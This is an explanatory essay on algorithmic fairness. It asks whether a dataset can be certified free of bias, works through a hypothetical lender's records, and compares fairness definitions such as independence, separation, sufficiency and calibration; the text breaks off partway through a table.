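# Whether a dataset can be certified free of bias, and the fairness definitions that make the question precise

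## What it would mean to certify a dataset as free of bias

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how statistical models treat different groups of people, and what would make that treatment fair. These models help lenders, employers, doctors and judges make decisions about individuals. Developers build them from records of past cases, and a model that learns from skewed records can reproduce the skew in the decisions it informs. People who rely on these models would therefore like assurance about the records, ideally a certificate from an outsider that a dataset is free of bias, which raises the question of whether anyone could truthfully issue one.

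A certificate that a dataset is free of bias would have to say what it means by bias. Know-Center, an Austrian AI research centre, shows the difficulty in its white paper on certifying fairness with an example in which ten women and fifty men apply for a job. If the employer picks ten of each, every woman is selected but only one man in five is. If the employer picks a fifth of each, two women and ten men are selected. And if the men and women differ in education, it isn't obvious that equal fractions are fair either. Know-Center concludes that nobody can call an application fair in general, only "fair in the following sense", with the sense written out. The problem is, if anything, worse for datasets, because people call a dataset biased when it leaves some groups out, when its entries are wrong, and also when it accurately records an unequal world.

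### The lending records

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology" in this field in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, so precise wording matters here.

A lender's dataset might be a table with one row for each past applicant. Some columns, called features, hold what the lender knew when the person applied, such as income and existing debts. Another column holds the label, which is the recorded outcome, here whether the person repaid. Repayment is the positive outcome and default is the negative one. Protected groups are groups, such as races or sexes, between which unequal treatment is a concern.

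The lender has records of 100 applicants in group A, of whom 50 repaid, and 100 in group B, of whom 32 repaid. This example assumes that all 200 received loans, since a real lender never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. A group's base rate is the share of its members with a positive outcome, here repayment, which is 0.50 in A and 0.32 in B.

Even in this example, standard measures of bias can support different verdicts. AWS's *Pre-training Bias Metrics*, a page in the documentation for Amazon's cloud services, lists eight measures that a developer can compute on a dataset before training. One of them, class imbalance, compares the number of people in each group. For the lender it is exactly 0, because the groups are the same size. Another, the difference in proportions of labels, is the gap between the base rates, and for the lender it is 0.18. These results are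 compatible because the two measures describe different things. But a certifier who had to answer yes or no would have to choose between them, and the records give no basis for choosing.

The 0.18 is also ambiguous on its own, because the table of records would look the same whether clerks lost some of group B's payments or more people in group B lost their jobs and actually defaulted.

### Scores, classifiers and their errors

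Now suppose the lender trains a model on the records. The model takes a person's features and produces a score, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the chance that the person will repay. The lender then picks a threshold, say 0.5, and gives a yes to everyone above it and a no to everyone below. A rule that gives each person a yes or a no is called a classifier.

Suppose the model is crude and produces only two scores, 0.8 and 0.2. In group A, 50 people get a score of 0.8, and 40 of them repaid. The other 50 get 0.2, and 10 of them repaid. In group B only 20 people get 0.8, of whom 16 repaid, while 80 get 0.2, of whom 16 repaid. With the threshold at 0.5, each group has a two-by-two table that sets the classifier's answer against what the person did:

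| Classifier's answer | A, repaid | A, defaulted | B, repaid | B, defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40 | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| No | 10 | 40 | 16 | 64 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 32 | 68 |

Most of the arguments about fairness between groups are arguments about a few fractions that one can read off this table.

| Rate | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | of everyone in the group, the share who repaid | 50/100 = 50% | 32/100 = 32% |
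| False positive rate | of those who defaulted, the share who got a yes | 10/50 = 20% | 4/68 ≈ 6% |
| False negative rate | of those who repaid, the share who got a no | 10/50 = 20% | 16/32 = 50% |
| Positive predictive value | of those who got a yes, the share who repaid | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |

The two error rates are calculated separately among people who repaid and people who did not, while positive predictive value is calculated among the people the classifier approved. Approvals can therefore be equally reliable in both groups, at 80%, even though the classifier refuses half of the good payers in group B and only a fifth of those in group A. The lender and a critic could quote different rows of the table, and both figures would be correct.

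The meaning of false positives and false negatives also depends on which outcome counts as positive. For the lender, a false positive is a loan that went bad, and a false negative is a reliable person who got no loan. The University of Toronto's lecture notes *Fairness in Machine Learning* use the example of bail, where the positive outcome is reoffending, so a false positive is someone the tool flagged as dangerous who then did nothing wrong. Because applicants have most to fear from false negatives and defendants from false positives, anyone applying a finding about "false positive rates" from one setting to the other needs to swap the two terms.

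The AWS documentation raises a less obvious problem of the same sort, because its example of a positive label is the acceptance of an application. If the lender's label column recorded acceptances, a model trained on it would learn to imitate the loan officers' decisions. The model would need repayment labels to learn which applicants repay.

### Records, model and decisions

People use "free of bias" to describe a dataset's records, a model trained on them, or the decisions made with that model. A claim that is true of one can be false of another, and some claims make sense for only one.

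Error rates are the clearest case. If the classifier's answers are deleted from the lender's file, the two-by-two table loses its "Yes" and "No" rows. The remaining totals give base rates and head counts, but they are not enough to compute a false negative rate. A dataset with no predictions or decisions has no error rates, so the claim that its error rates are equal across groups is neither true nor false. AWS divides its measures in the same way. Its pre-training measures do not depend on any model's output, while those in AWS's *Post-training Data and Model Bias* need a model's predictions, which the analyst can then compare with the observed labels for each group.

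One also cannot infer the model's behaviour from the records. The base rates in the lender's file differ by 18 percentage points, but the classifier gives a positive prediction to 50 people in A and 20 in B, a gap of 30 points. AWS's *Difference in Positive Proportions in Predicted Labels (DPPL)* compares these two gaps, and by its test, bias in positive proportions has increased after training. The gap widened without any new prejudice because the threshold turned moderate differences in estimated risk into yes-or-no answers, and fewer people in B were above it.

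The gap between the groups also depends on the threshold the lender chooses. If the lender lowers it to 0.1, everyone is approved, and at 0.9 nobody is, so the gap is zero in both cases even though the records and scores haven't changed. In many settings, a person also decides how to use the score. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg et al., 2016) points out that a risk score in law or medicine usually goes to a human expert as one input to a larger decision. A judge or loan officer who overrides the score for some people and not others can introduce a disparity that no inspection of the dataset or model would find.

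Standards writers do not always distinguish these objects. ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a report from a European standards body, defines a measure of "representation bias" as the rate of favourable outcomes in the protected group divided by the rate in a reference group. A ratio below 0.8 is often taken as a warning sign. In the report's first example, a tool selects 80 of 100 job applicants from one area for interview and 56 of 100 from another, a ratio of 0.70. ETSI then applies the same formula to the Adult dataset, an extract from the 1994 US census that is widely used in this field. The label in Adult is whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the dataset, 10.9% of the women and 30.6% of the men did, a ratio of 0.36.

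The job-screening ratio describes a set of decisions, and one can ask whoever runs the tool to justify them. The Adult ratio describes recorded incomes. Nobody selected these people for a high income by running a tool over them, and a census with no errors in it at all could produce the same 0.36. Both numbers are worth knowing, but it seems a mistake to give them the same name and the same warning line. (The lender's base rates, incidentally, have a ratio of 0.64.)

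*Fairness Score and Process Standardization* (2022), which proposes a single fairness score as the basis for issuing certificates, similarly blurs the distinction between a dataset and a classifier trained on it. Its results table lists scores "for the datasets", including Adult, but also has a column for average odds difference, which compares a classifier's error rates between groups. At least some of the results must therefore describe a classifier, and a different classifier trained on the same dataset could have produced different results.

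### What a certifier has to name

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for certifying things such as boilers and laboratory tests, defines certification as a statement by an independent third party that someone has demonstrated the fulfilment of "specified requirements". If the supplier makes the statement instead, it is a declaration. The vocabulary lists data among the things that can have requirements to meet, so certification can apply to a dataset. But a specified requirement is a need or expectation that somebody has stated, and "free of bias" doesn't state one. The vocabulary does use the words "freedom from bias", but in a note on impartiality, as something to expect of the assessment.

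To get from the slogan to a requirement, the certifier has to name a property, a population, a use, a tolerance and the evidence.

The property is the sense in which the dataset is supposed to be unbiased, such as equal head counts, equal base rates, or labels that match the bank statements. According to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Scope of certification*, which reproduces an ISO/IEC definition, the scope of a product certification has to identify the standard that the product meets, including its publication date. A single fairness score doesn't adequately identify the property, because two datasets with different properties can get the same score.

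Naming the population means saying which people the claim covers and which groups the certifier compared. The lender's file has equal numbers from A and B, but it might still contain far more men than women, or hardly anyone over sixty. *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* asks who decides on the protected attributes, which matters because a certifier can only find disparities between groups that somebody chose to look at. Know-Center would have the developer settle, before certification starts, which groups are vulnerable, in which region the application will run and which law applies.

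A certificate needs to name the use it covers. AIhub's *A Principled Approach for Data Bias Mitigation* (2026) describes a hypothetical bank that wants to predict whether people will repay their loans. Following common practice, the bank trains its model on a public dataset, in this case Adult. Adult's labels record whether a person earns more than $50,000, but many people who earn less repay their debts. A certificate that these labels are accurate could therefore be true but of little help to the bank. ETSI says more generally that a dataset's quality is relative to its intended use.

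A certificate also needs a tolerance, because two groups will almost never have exactly equal rates of anything, and a demand for exact equality would fail nearly every dataset. *Towards Fairness Certification in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) therefore asks certifiers to specify how far each fairness equation may be violated and to declare how much accuracy a developer may give up to satisfy it. The choice of tolerance can decide the result. The lender's file passes if its base rates may differ by up to 20 percentage points, but fails if they may differ by only 5 points or if the ratio between them has to be at least 0.8.

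Evidence covers what the certifier examined and how they allowed for uncertainty. Testing laboratories call the second part a decision rule. Hong Kong's Innovation and Technology Commission quotes the ISO/IEC definition, under which the rule describes how a laboratory accounts for measurement uncertainty when it states that something conforms. The clauses reproduced by IECEx, a certification system for equipment in explosive atmospheres, require the laboratory to document the rule and the risk of wrongly passing or failing an item. Most fairness audits are less strict. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the standard practice as computing one metric on one test set and comparing it with a fixed threshold, which raises false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones.

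Computer scientists also use "certify" to mean proving something mathematically, and such a proof can serve as evidence too. *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (2023) considers the case where up to n labels in a dataset are wrong because of past prejudice, and nobody knows which. A prediction about a person counts as fair if it would stay the same under every possible correction of those labels. This is hard to check because there are so many possible corrections, more than 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> for the lender's 200 labels with n set to 10. A successful proof is stronger than any test on a sample, but it covers only one prediction by one learning method. It also holds only if n is at least the number of wrong labels, which somebody has to judge using information from outside the data.

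For the lender's file, a complete statement might be that, among the 200 people on record with this lender, and for the purpose of training a model to predict repayment, groups A and B each make up half of the rows to within 5 percentage points, by a full count of the file. This is true, and anyone with access to the file can check it. A statement with the same people, purpose, tolerance and count, but claiming that A and B have equal repayment rates, would be false by a wide margin.

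## The different things "bias" in a dataset can mean

People use "bias" for at least four different complaints about a dataset, and each needs a different comparison. Anyone with the lender's file can count the rows in each group, but most of these complaints are harder to check because they compare the file with something outside it.

| Meaning of "bias" | Example at the lender | Standard outside the data |
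|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative sampling | The file leaves out everyone the lender turned down | The population on which the lender will use the model |
| Mismeasurement | Clerks entered some of group B's repayments as defaults | What people really did, or the quality the label stands in for |
| Accurate record of an unjust past | More people in B defaulted because employers laid them off first | A judgement about what would have happened in a just world |
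| A learner's assumptions | The training method assumes that more income never makes repayment less likely | The actual pattern among future applicants |

Computer scientists also use "bias" to mean the assumptions built into a learning algorithm. These belong to the training method, not the dataset, but an unqualified promise of "no bias" would cover them.

### People missing from the file

The example has so far assumed that all 200 applicants received loans. Suppose instead that the lender had lent only to people its classifier approved. It would then have repayment labels for 50 people in group A, of whom 40 repaid, and for 20 people in group B, of whom 16 repaid. The base rate in this smaller file is 80% in both groups. A certificate of equal repayment rates would be correct for the file but not for all the applicants, because 50% of group A and 32% of group B would have repaid if everyone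 had received a loan.

This is a case of selection bias. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, describe a bank in the same position, which can test its model only on people it approved in the past, and warn that the result may not hold for all applicants. The lender still has the features of the people it refused, but by the model's measure it approved no similar people whose outcomes it could use to guess theirs. Everyone it approved had a score of 0.8, and everyone it refused had a score of 0.2.

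Someone also has to choose which population the dataset should represent. Fawkes and colleagues argue that it should at least include everyone the model will be used on, and that it sometimes needs to be wider. If women know that a firm doesn't hire women, few will apply, and a dataset that perfectly represents the firm's applicants would contain no sign of the problem.

### Labels that stand in for something else

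A clerk who records a repayment as a default makes a measurement error that can be found by checking a bank statement. A harder case is a label that accurately records the wrong thing. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) uses "construct" for a quality that a decision should be based on but that nobody can observe directly. Creditworthiness is a construct, and whether someone repaid a particular loan is a proxy for it.

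The choice of proxy can matter a great deal. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to pick patients with complex health needs for extra care. The algorithm's label, however, was medical cost. The researchers compared risk scores, costs and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

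The algorithm looked unbiased when judged by cost but biased when judged by health. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Both results can hold because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this difference to barriers that keep poorer patients from getting care and to how the health system treats Black patients. They simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick, which raised the Black share of automatic enrolments from 17.7% to 46.5%.

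The researchers also trained new models on this hospital's data, changing only the label. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group was Black, compared with 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. They did not have to correct any entries to produce this difference. None of the models used race as a feature, so deleting a race column would not have prevented it.

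The researchers could find the problem because they had a measure of health besides cost, the number of chronic conditions. That number is also a proxy, since patients usually have to see a doctor to be diagnosed, and unequal access to doctors would probably make the gap look smaller than it is. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests, which depend less on a doctor's judgement, also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

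Criminal justice has a similar problem but lacks an equally good second measure. Tools that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending learn from arrests, because nobody has a record of every offence. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for crimes that police go looking for, such as drug and traffic offences. Some researchers have therefore preferred arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion.

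To test this, Fogliato and colleagues analysed about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one offender and one victim. After adjusting for differences between states, they found that police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, police generally arrested White offenders more often, largely because arrest rates were lower in places with larger shares of Black offenders. In their regressions, the strength and even the direction of the link between race and arrest depended on which crimes they included. The error in arrest labels therefore has no fixed direction, and a single correction factor for race would not remove it. The incident records are also an incomplete benchmark because they omit unreported crimes.

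*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) estimates the bias in the COMPAS dataset, a widely used set of records on defendants in Broward County, Florida, that includes their scores from the COMPAS risk tool. It defines the bias as the gap in recidivism rates between otherwise similar Black and white people, and arrives at 12.42% to 19.01%, depending on the method. The paper calls its evidence a strong indication, though not conclusive proof, that biased arrest data are responsible. But treating the whole gap as mismeasurement means assuming that otherwise similar Black and white defendants reoffend equally often. The dataset can't confirm that, because it doesn't record undetected offences.

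### Accurate records of an unjust past

Now suppose that every label in the lender's file is right, and that people in group B defaulted more often because local employers laid them off first. An auditor who compared the file with bank statements would find nothing to correct. Someone could still object that using the file carries the employers' discrimination into the lender's decisions. This objection rests on a view about how people's lives should have gone.

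In *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) give the example of a company that trains a model on current salaries to set new employees' pay. The payroll is accurate, but the company suspects that discrimination has lowered women's pay by up to $10,000 each. The researchers consider every dataset in which each woman's salary is raised by between $0 and $10,000. Depending on which of these datasets the model is trained on, the salary it proposes for one new employee ranges from $68,000 to $83,000. The researchers point out that someone could equally hold that men are overpaid, which leads to a different set of alternative datasets. Better payroll records would not settle whether women are underpaid or men are overpaid.

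The organisation that collects the data can also cause the differences it records. Fawkes and colleagues describe a bank that sets interest rates with one model and predicts repayment with another. If the bank charges one group higher rates, that group will find it harder to repay, and the resulting defaults will be real. A model trained on this data would seem to justify lending less to that group.

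These problems are common in the datasets that fairness researchers use to test their methods. Fawkes and colleagues reviewed a standard collection of these datasets, leaving out those with no concrete decision attached, such as Adult, the census extract. In their appendix, they assess 12 datasets. Nine use a proxy label, 11 have selection bias, and in 11 the organisation's own policies affect the outcome. Eight have all three problems, and all 12 have at least one. These counts don't quite match the paper's summary, which lists 14 datasets and rates of 69%, 85% and 85% for the three problems. The assessments are the researchers' judgements about each dataset and its likely use, not measurements of how large the bias is. Some of the datasets are also closely related, such as two versions of the COMPAS records.

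### What any learner has to assume

Suppose the lender knows three yes-or-no facts about each applicant, so there are eight possible kinds of applicant. The file covers five of these kinds, and everyone of the same kind had the same outcome. Eight rules agree with the file, because a rule can predict either repayment or default for each of the three unseen kinds. For any unseen kind, four of these rules predict repayment and four predict default. A learner with no preference among the rules could only guess at random.

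In *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search*, Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019) trace this argument to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell and prove a general version. They define a learner's bias towards a target as its chance of hitting the target minus a random pick's chance. In the lender's case, a random pick finds the right rule one time in eight. A learner that always picks the same rule, perhaps because it is the simplest, has a bias of 7/8 towards that rule and −1/8 towards each of the other seven. These biases add up to zero, and they prove this holds for every learner. They also prove that a learner with no bias towards the right answer does no better than random guessing.

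The theorem means that a learner free of bias in every sense of the word would be useless. It isn't evidence that discrimination is inevitable, because the bias it describes is not prejudice. But a learner's assumptions can also harm one group in particular. If the method fits a single simple rule to everyone, and income predicts repayment differently in A and B, the rule will tend to suit whichever group has more rows. This can happen even if every row is accurate and the file represents the population perfectly.

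### Repairs that work against each other

Suppose that group B makes up four fifths of the lender's market, but the file has 100 rows from each group, so B is underrepresented. Suppose also that clerks entered 18 of B's repayments as defaults, so 9% of the 200 labels are wrong. The lender corrects the sampling by adding 300 more people from group B, whose payments the same clerks recorded with the same error rate. The file now matches the market's proportions, but 72 of its 500 labels (14.4%) are wrong.

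A lender that wants to undo past injustice can also make the labels less accurate. If the records are accurate, changing 18 of B's defaults to repayments would give both groups a base rate of 50% and remove the effect of the layoffs from the file, but those 18 labels would be false. A model trained on the new labels would overestimate how many people in B can currently repay, and some borrowers in B would take on debts they can't afford.

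An auditor also can't safely assess each problem separately and add up the results. Fawkes and colleagues trained a classifier on the Adult dataset to have matching error rates across groups, and asked how unequal the true error rates could be if up to 5% of the labels were wrong and up to 5% of the population was missing. In the worst case, the gap reached the largest value the measure can take. This is an upper bound, and the real gap might be small. Comparisons of approval rates were less affected in their experiments because they don't use the labels. For some other measures, the two problems together had a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects, so there is no simple rule for combining them.

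### Two assumptions that the records can't test

Friedler and colleagues formalize the distinction between a construct and its measurement. They define a space as a set of people with a distance between each pair, which is small if the two are alike for the purpose of the decision. In the construct space, the distance is based on the qualities that ought to matter, such as a student's potential, while in the observed space it is based on what was measured, such as test scores. Model builders have access only to the observed space, so they need an assumption about how it relates to the construct space.

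One such assumption is "what you see is what you get". It holds if some mapping from the construct space to the observed space changes the distance between any two people by no more than a small amount ε:

|d<sub>construct</sub>(p, q) − d<sub>observed</sub>(f(p), f(q))| ≤ ε for all people p and q.

In a college admissions office, this would mean that some combination of test scores and grades ranks applicants' true ability about right.

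The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups have almost the same distribution in the construct space. Friedler and colleagues measure the difference by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that members of one group would have to move for its distribution to match the other's. Someone who makes this assumption attributes large differences between groups in the observed space to structural bias, which they define as a recording process that distorts distances between groups more than distances within them. They cite research suggesting that verbal questions in the SAT, a US college entrance test, work differently for African-American students.

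*Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) states both assumptions more simply. Let Y′ be the construct, Y the recorded label and Z the group. "What you see is what you get" then means that Y′ = Y, and "we're all equal" means that Y′ is independent of Z. Both assumptions involve Y′, which the dataset does not record.

For the lender, let Y′ be whether a person actually repaid. All 100 people in B have loans again, and the file records that 32 of them repaid. Two different worlds fit it:

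| Group B | Accurate-records world | Lost-payments world |
|---|---|---|
| People who repaid | 32 | 50 |
| Repayments that clerks entered as defaults | 0 | 18 |
| Repayments in the file | 32 | 32 |

If group A's labels are correct, "what you see is what you get" is true in the accurate-records world, and "we're all equal" is true in the lost-payments world. The file is identical in both worlds, so a test that uses only its rows must return the same verdict in both, and that verdict is wrong in one of them.

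If clerks never enter a default as a repayment, the recorded repayment rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of repayments that clerks entered correctly. The recorded rate of 0.32 could come from a true rate of 0.32 with every repayment entered correctly, or from a true rate of 0.50 with 64% of repayments entered correctly. More rows would make the estimate of the recorded rate more precise, but they would not show which true rate produced it.

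An analyst can't use the features to show that recorded defaults are wrong without making another assumption about true outcomes. If 18 of B's recorded defaulters had high incomes and little debt, those records would look suspicious. But to conclude that these people really repaid, the analyst has to assume that income and debt predict repayment in the same way in both groups.

Many other worlds lie between these two. Yeom and Tschantz think both assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly in practice, and propose a number α for the fraction of the recorded gap that is real. If α is one half, 41 people in B repaid and clerks lost nine payments. The rows are also consistent with a world in which clerks credited B with payments that nobody made, and fewer than 32 people repaid.

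A classifier that reproduces the labels perfectly makes no mistakes if the records are accurate, but if payments are missing from them, it refuses 18 people who would have repaid. A classifier that approves 50 people in each group could be right about everyone if payments are missing, but if the records are accurate, it lends to at least 18 people in B who will default. Yeom and Tschantz prove that if approval rates are equal, accuracy averaged over the two groups can be at most 1 minus half the true gap in repayment rates, which is 91% for a gap of 0.18. Friedler and colleagues conclude more generally that a remedy suited to one assumption is unfair or discriminatory under the other, so anyone who picks a remedy should say which assumption they are making.

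"We're all equal" can also mean that the groups do differ, but only because of circumstances outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school, and that the decision should disregard the difference. Friedler and colleagues treat both readings as a single axiom because the mathematics is the same, but quite different evidence is relevant to each. If bank statements showed that only 32 people in B repaid, someone who holds the second reading could accept this and still say that the lender should treat the groups as equal.

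### What outside evidence can settle

The lender can often find out which world it is in by checking records outside the file. It could pick 20 of B's 68 recorded defaults at random and ask for the bank statements. In the accurate-records world, all 20 are real defaults. In the lost-payments world, about five should turn out to be repayments, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 1,700. Checking 20 defaults is therefore enough to tell the two worlds apart, but the lender would need more statements to distinguish no lost payments from one or two. The audit tests only whether people repaid, not whether repayment is a good proxy for creditworthiness or whether the layoffs were just.

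An audit like this can also put an upper limit on the number of wrong labels. Some guarantees, such as the nearest-neighbour proofs described earlier, need only this limit. Meyer and colleagues generalise the idea as "dataset multiplicity". They define the set of all datasets that might be the correct one, and ask whether a person's prediction would be the same whichever one the model was trained on. For example, if somebody inspects part of a collection of emails and estimates that at most 2% have the wrong spam label, the set contains every version of the collection with up to 2% of its labels changed.

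For linear models, researchers can check exactly whether k label errors could change a prediction, without training on every version of the dataset. A least-squares model's prediction for a person is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend only on the features. With labels coded as +1 and −1, the classifier predicts yes if the sum is above zero. The worst case for k errors comes from flipping the k labels that would move the sum furthest toward the other side of zero. If the prediction stays the same after these flips, no set of k or fewer label errors could have changed it.

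Such guarantees weaken quickly as the share of labels that may be wrong grows. When Meyer and colleagues allowed 0.1% of labels to be wrong, 93.9% of predictions on a mortgage dataset and 91.1% on an income dataset were safe. At 1% the figures were 61.3% and 50.7%, and at 5% they were 0.4% and 1.7%. In the lost-payments world, 9% of the lender's labels are wrong, so such a guarantee would probably cover almost nobody.

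Knowing which labels could be wrong helps considerably. On the income data, no prediction was safe when any 12% of the labels could be wrong. When the errors could affect only White people with a positive label, more than 60% of predictions were safe. The lender might similarly have evidence that its clerks lost payments only from group B and never invented any.

The same approach extends to people missing from the dataset. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni built a tool that can check whether a prediction would stay the same under every way of adding a stated number of rows, even when there are infinitely many ways (*Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, 2021). On the COMPAS data, it certified 89.0% of predictions when up to 0.05% of the rows might be missing, but only 9.2% of predictions when up to 1% might be.

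The protection can also differ widely between groups. When up to 0.4% of the COMPAS labels might be wrong, the tool certified predictions for 50.4% of White women and no Black people. The tool can fail to certify a stable prediction, but when the researchers altered the data at random and retrained, more predictions also changed for Black people than for White people. A certificate that gave only the overall rate would not show this difference.

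The proofs also concern stability, not accuracy. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge in the decision-tree paper that their tool may certify that a model will always give a particular person the same answer, even when that answer is wrong.

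## Three ways to define fairness between groups

Even if every label in the lender's file is correct, people can disagree about whether the lender's classifier treats groups A and B fairly. By 2018 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had described at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, according to *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), which introduces an IBM toolkit for measuring bias. Most of the definitions that compare groups are versions of independence, separation or sufficiency.

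All three definitions draw on the same facts about a person. As before, Z is the person's group and Y is the label (1 for repayment, 0 for default). D is the decision (1 for a yes, 0 for a no). The expression P(D = 1 | Z = A) means the probability of a yes for someone in group A, which is the share of group A that gets a yes.

Independence holds if every group has the same chance of a yes:

P(D = 1 | Z = A) = P(D = 1 | Z = B)

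Independence is also called demographic parity or statistical parity. It addresses the complaint that a lender approves one group less often than another, which a person can make without knowing who would have repaid. In *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) therefore find it appealing when nobody can tell which past decisions were right, for example when a firm's hiring records reflect its managers' prejudices. Independence does not limit how the lender picks people within each group.

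Separation holds if people with the same outcome have the same chance of a yes in every group:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, Z = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, Z = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

This equation compares false positive rates when y = 0 and true positive rates when y = 1. The true positive rate is 1 minus the false negative rate, so separation requires both error rates to be equal across groups. It addresses the complaint that a person in B who would repay is less likely to get a loan than a person in A who would repay. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed this criterion under the name "equalized odds" in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Separation allows approval rates to differ, but only as far as the groups' repayment rates account for the difference.

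Sufficiency holds if people with the same prediction have the same repayment rate in every group:

P(Y = 1 | D = d, Z = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = d, Z = B), for d = 0 and d = 1

Sufficiency requires that a yes, or a score of 0.8, mean the same thing for people in either group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* points out that if people in A with a given score repaid more often than people in B with the same score, a loan officer would have a reason to treat them differently. Sufficiency still allows large gaps between the groups in approval rates and error rates.

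The equations for separation and sufficiency are the same except that Y and D are swapped, and the two are easy to confuse in conversation. Separation is about the share of good payers who got loans, and sufficiency is about the share of people with loans who were good payers.

### Applying the definitions to the lender

The lender approves the people its model scores at 0.8 and refuses those it scores at 0.2. The counts from the earlier two-by-two table give the following results:

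| Criterion | Share compared | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | of everyone, those approved | 50/100 = 50% | 20/100 = 20% | No |
| Separation, y = 1 | of those who repaid, those approved | 40/50 = 80% | 16/32 = 50% | No |
| Separation, y = 0 | of those who defaulted, those approved | 10/50 = 20% | 4/68 ≈ 5.9% | No |
| Sufficiency, d = 1 | of those approved, those who repaid | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% | Yes |
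| Sufficiency, d = 0 | of those refused, those who repaid | 10/50 = 20% | 16/80 = 20% | Yes |

The classifier satisfies sufficiency and violates the other two. Separation fails for both outcomes, since people in B are less likely to get a loan whether or not they would repay it.

### Variants that are easy to mix up

Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker form of separation called equal opportunity, which applies only to people with the positive outcome. For a lender, it means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups. The lender's classifier fails this too, because it approves 80% of the people who would repay in one group and 50% in the other.

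The lender could fix that by also approving 48 of the 80 people in B who have a score of 0.2, chosen at random. On average 9.6 of them would repay, so 25.6 of the 32 good payers in B would be approved, or 80%, which satisfies equal opportunity. But the lender would also approve about 62% of the people in B who would default, compared with 20% in A. Separation, unlike equal opportunity, rules out this difference, which matters if a default harms the borrower as well as the bank.

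Which error rate to equalize depends on whom a mistake harms. Zafar and colleagues suggest equal false negative rates for loans and equal false positive rates for pretrial detention. The definition of a positive outcome matters here again. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe equal opportunity as equality of false positive rates, because the positive outcome in their examples is bad, such as a violent crime.

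All three criteria also apply to scores. Independence then means that the score has the same distribution in every group, or equivalently that the groups have equal selection rates at every possible threshold (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026, *The Pokémon Theorem*). Separation means that the score has the same distribution in every group among people who share an outcome. *Inherent Trade-Offs* uses a weaker form of separation that compares only averages. "Balance for the positive class" holds if people with positive outcomes have the same average score in each group, and "balance for the negative class" holds if people with negative outcomes do. The lender's good payers average 0.68 in A and 0.50 in B, and its defaulters average 0.32 in A and about 0.24 in B, so neither kind of balance holds.

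For sufficiency, the version with scores has a stronger relative, calibration within groups:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, Z = z) = s, for every score s and every group z

Sufficiency requires only that applicants with a score of 0.8 repay at the same rate in both groups, while calibration within groups also requires that rate to be 80%. The lender's scores meet both conditions. If the lender swapped the two scores, giving safer applicants 0.2 and riskier ones 0.8, sufficiency would still hold, but anyone who read the scores as probabilities would lend to the wrong people. The lender could easily fix this by replacing each score with the repayment rate of the applicants who received it.

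Corbett-Davies and Goel, as well as Chouldechova (2017) in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, use "calibration" for what others call sufficiency. Under their definition, the swapped scores count as calibrated. A certificate that described a score as calibrated would therefore need to include the equation that defines calibration.

Predictive parity is narrower than sufficiency because it requires only equal positive predictive values, which are calculated from the people approved. Suppose the lender turns away 10 of the 20 people in B who have a score of 0.8, and 8 of those 10 would have repaid. Of the 10 it still approves, 8 repay, so the positive predictive value in B is still 80% and predictive parity holds. But 24 of the 90 people it refuses in B would have repaid, or about 27%, compared with 20% in A, so its decisions no longer satisfy sufficiency. The lender is now holding B to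 a stricter standard than A, which a check of predictive parity would not reveal.

A lender can also have calibrated scores and fail predictive parity. Chouldechova explains that this can happen when the scores above the threshold have a different mix in each group. Suppose a more refined model uses three scores:

| Score | People in A | Repaid in A | People in B | Repaid in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
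| 0.8 | 40 | 32 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 45 | 9 | 75 | 15 |

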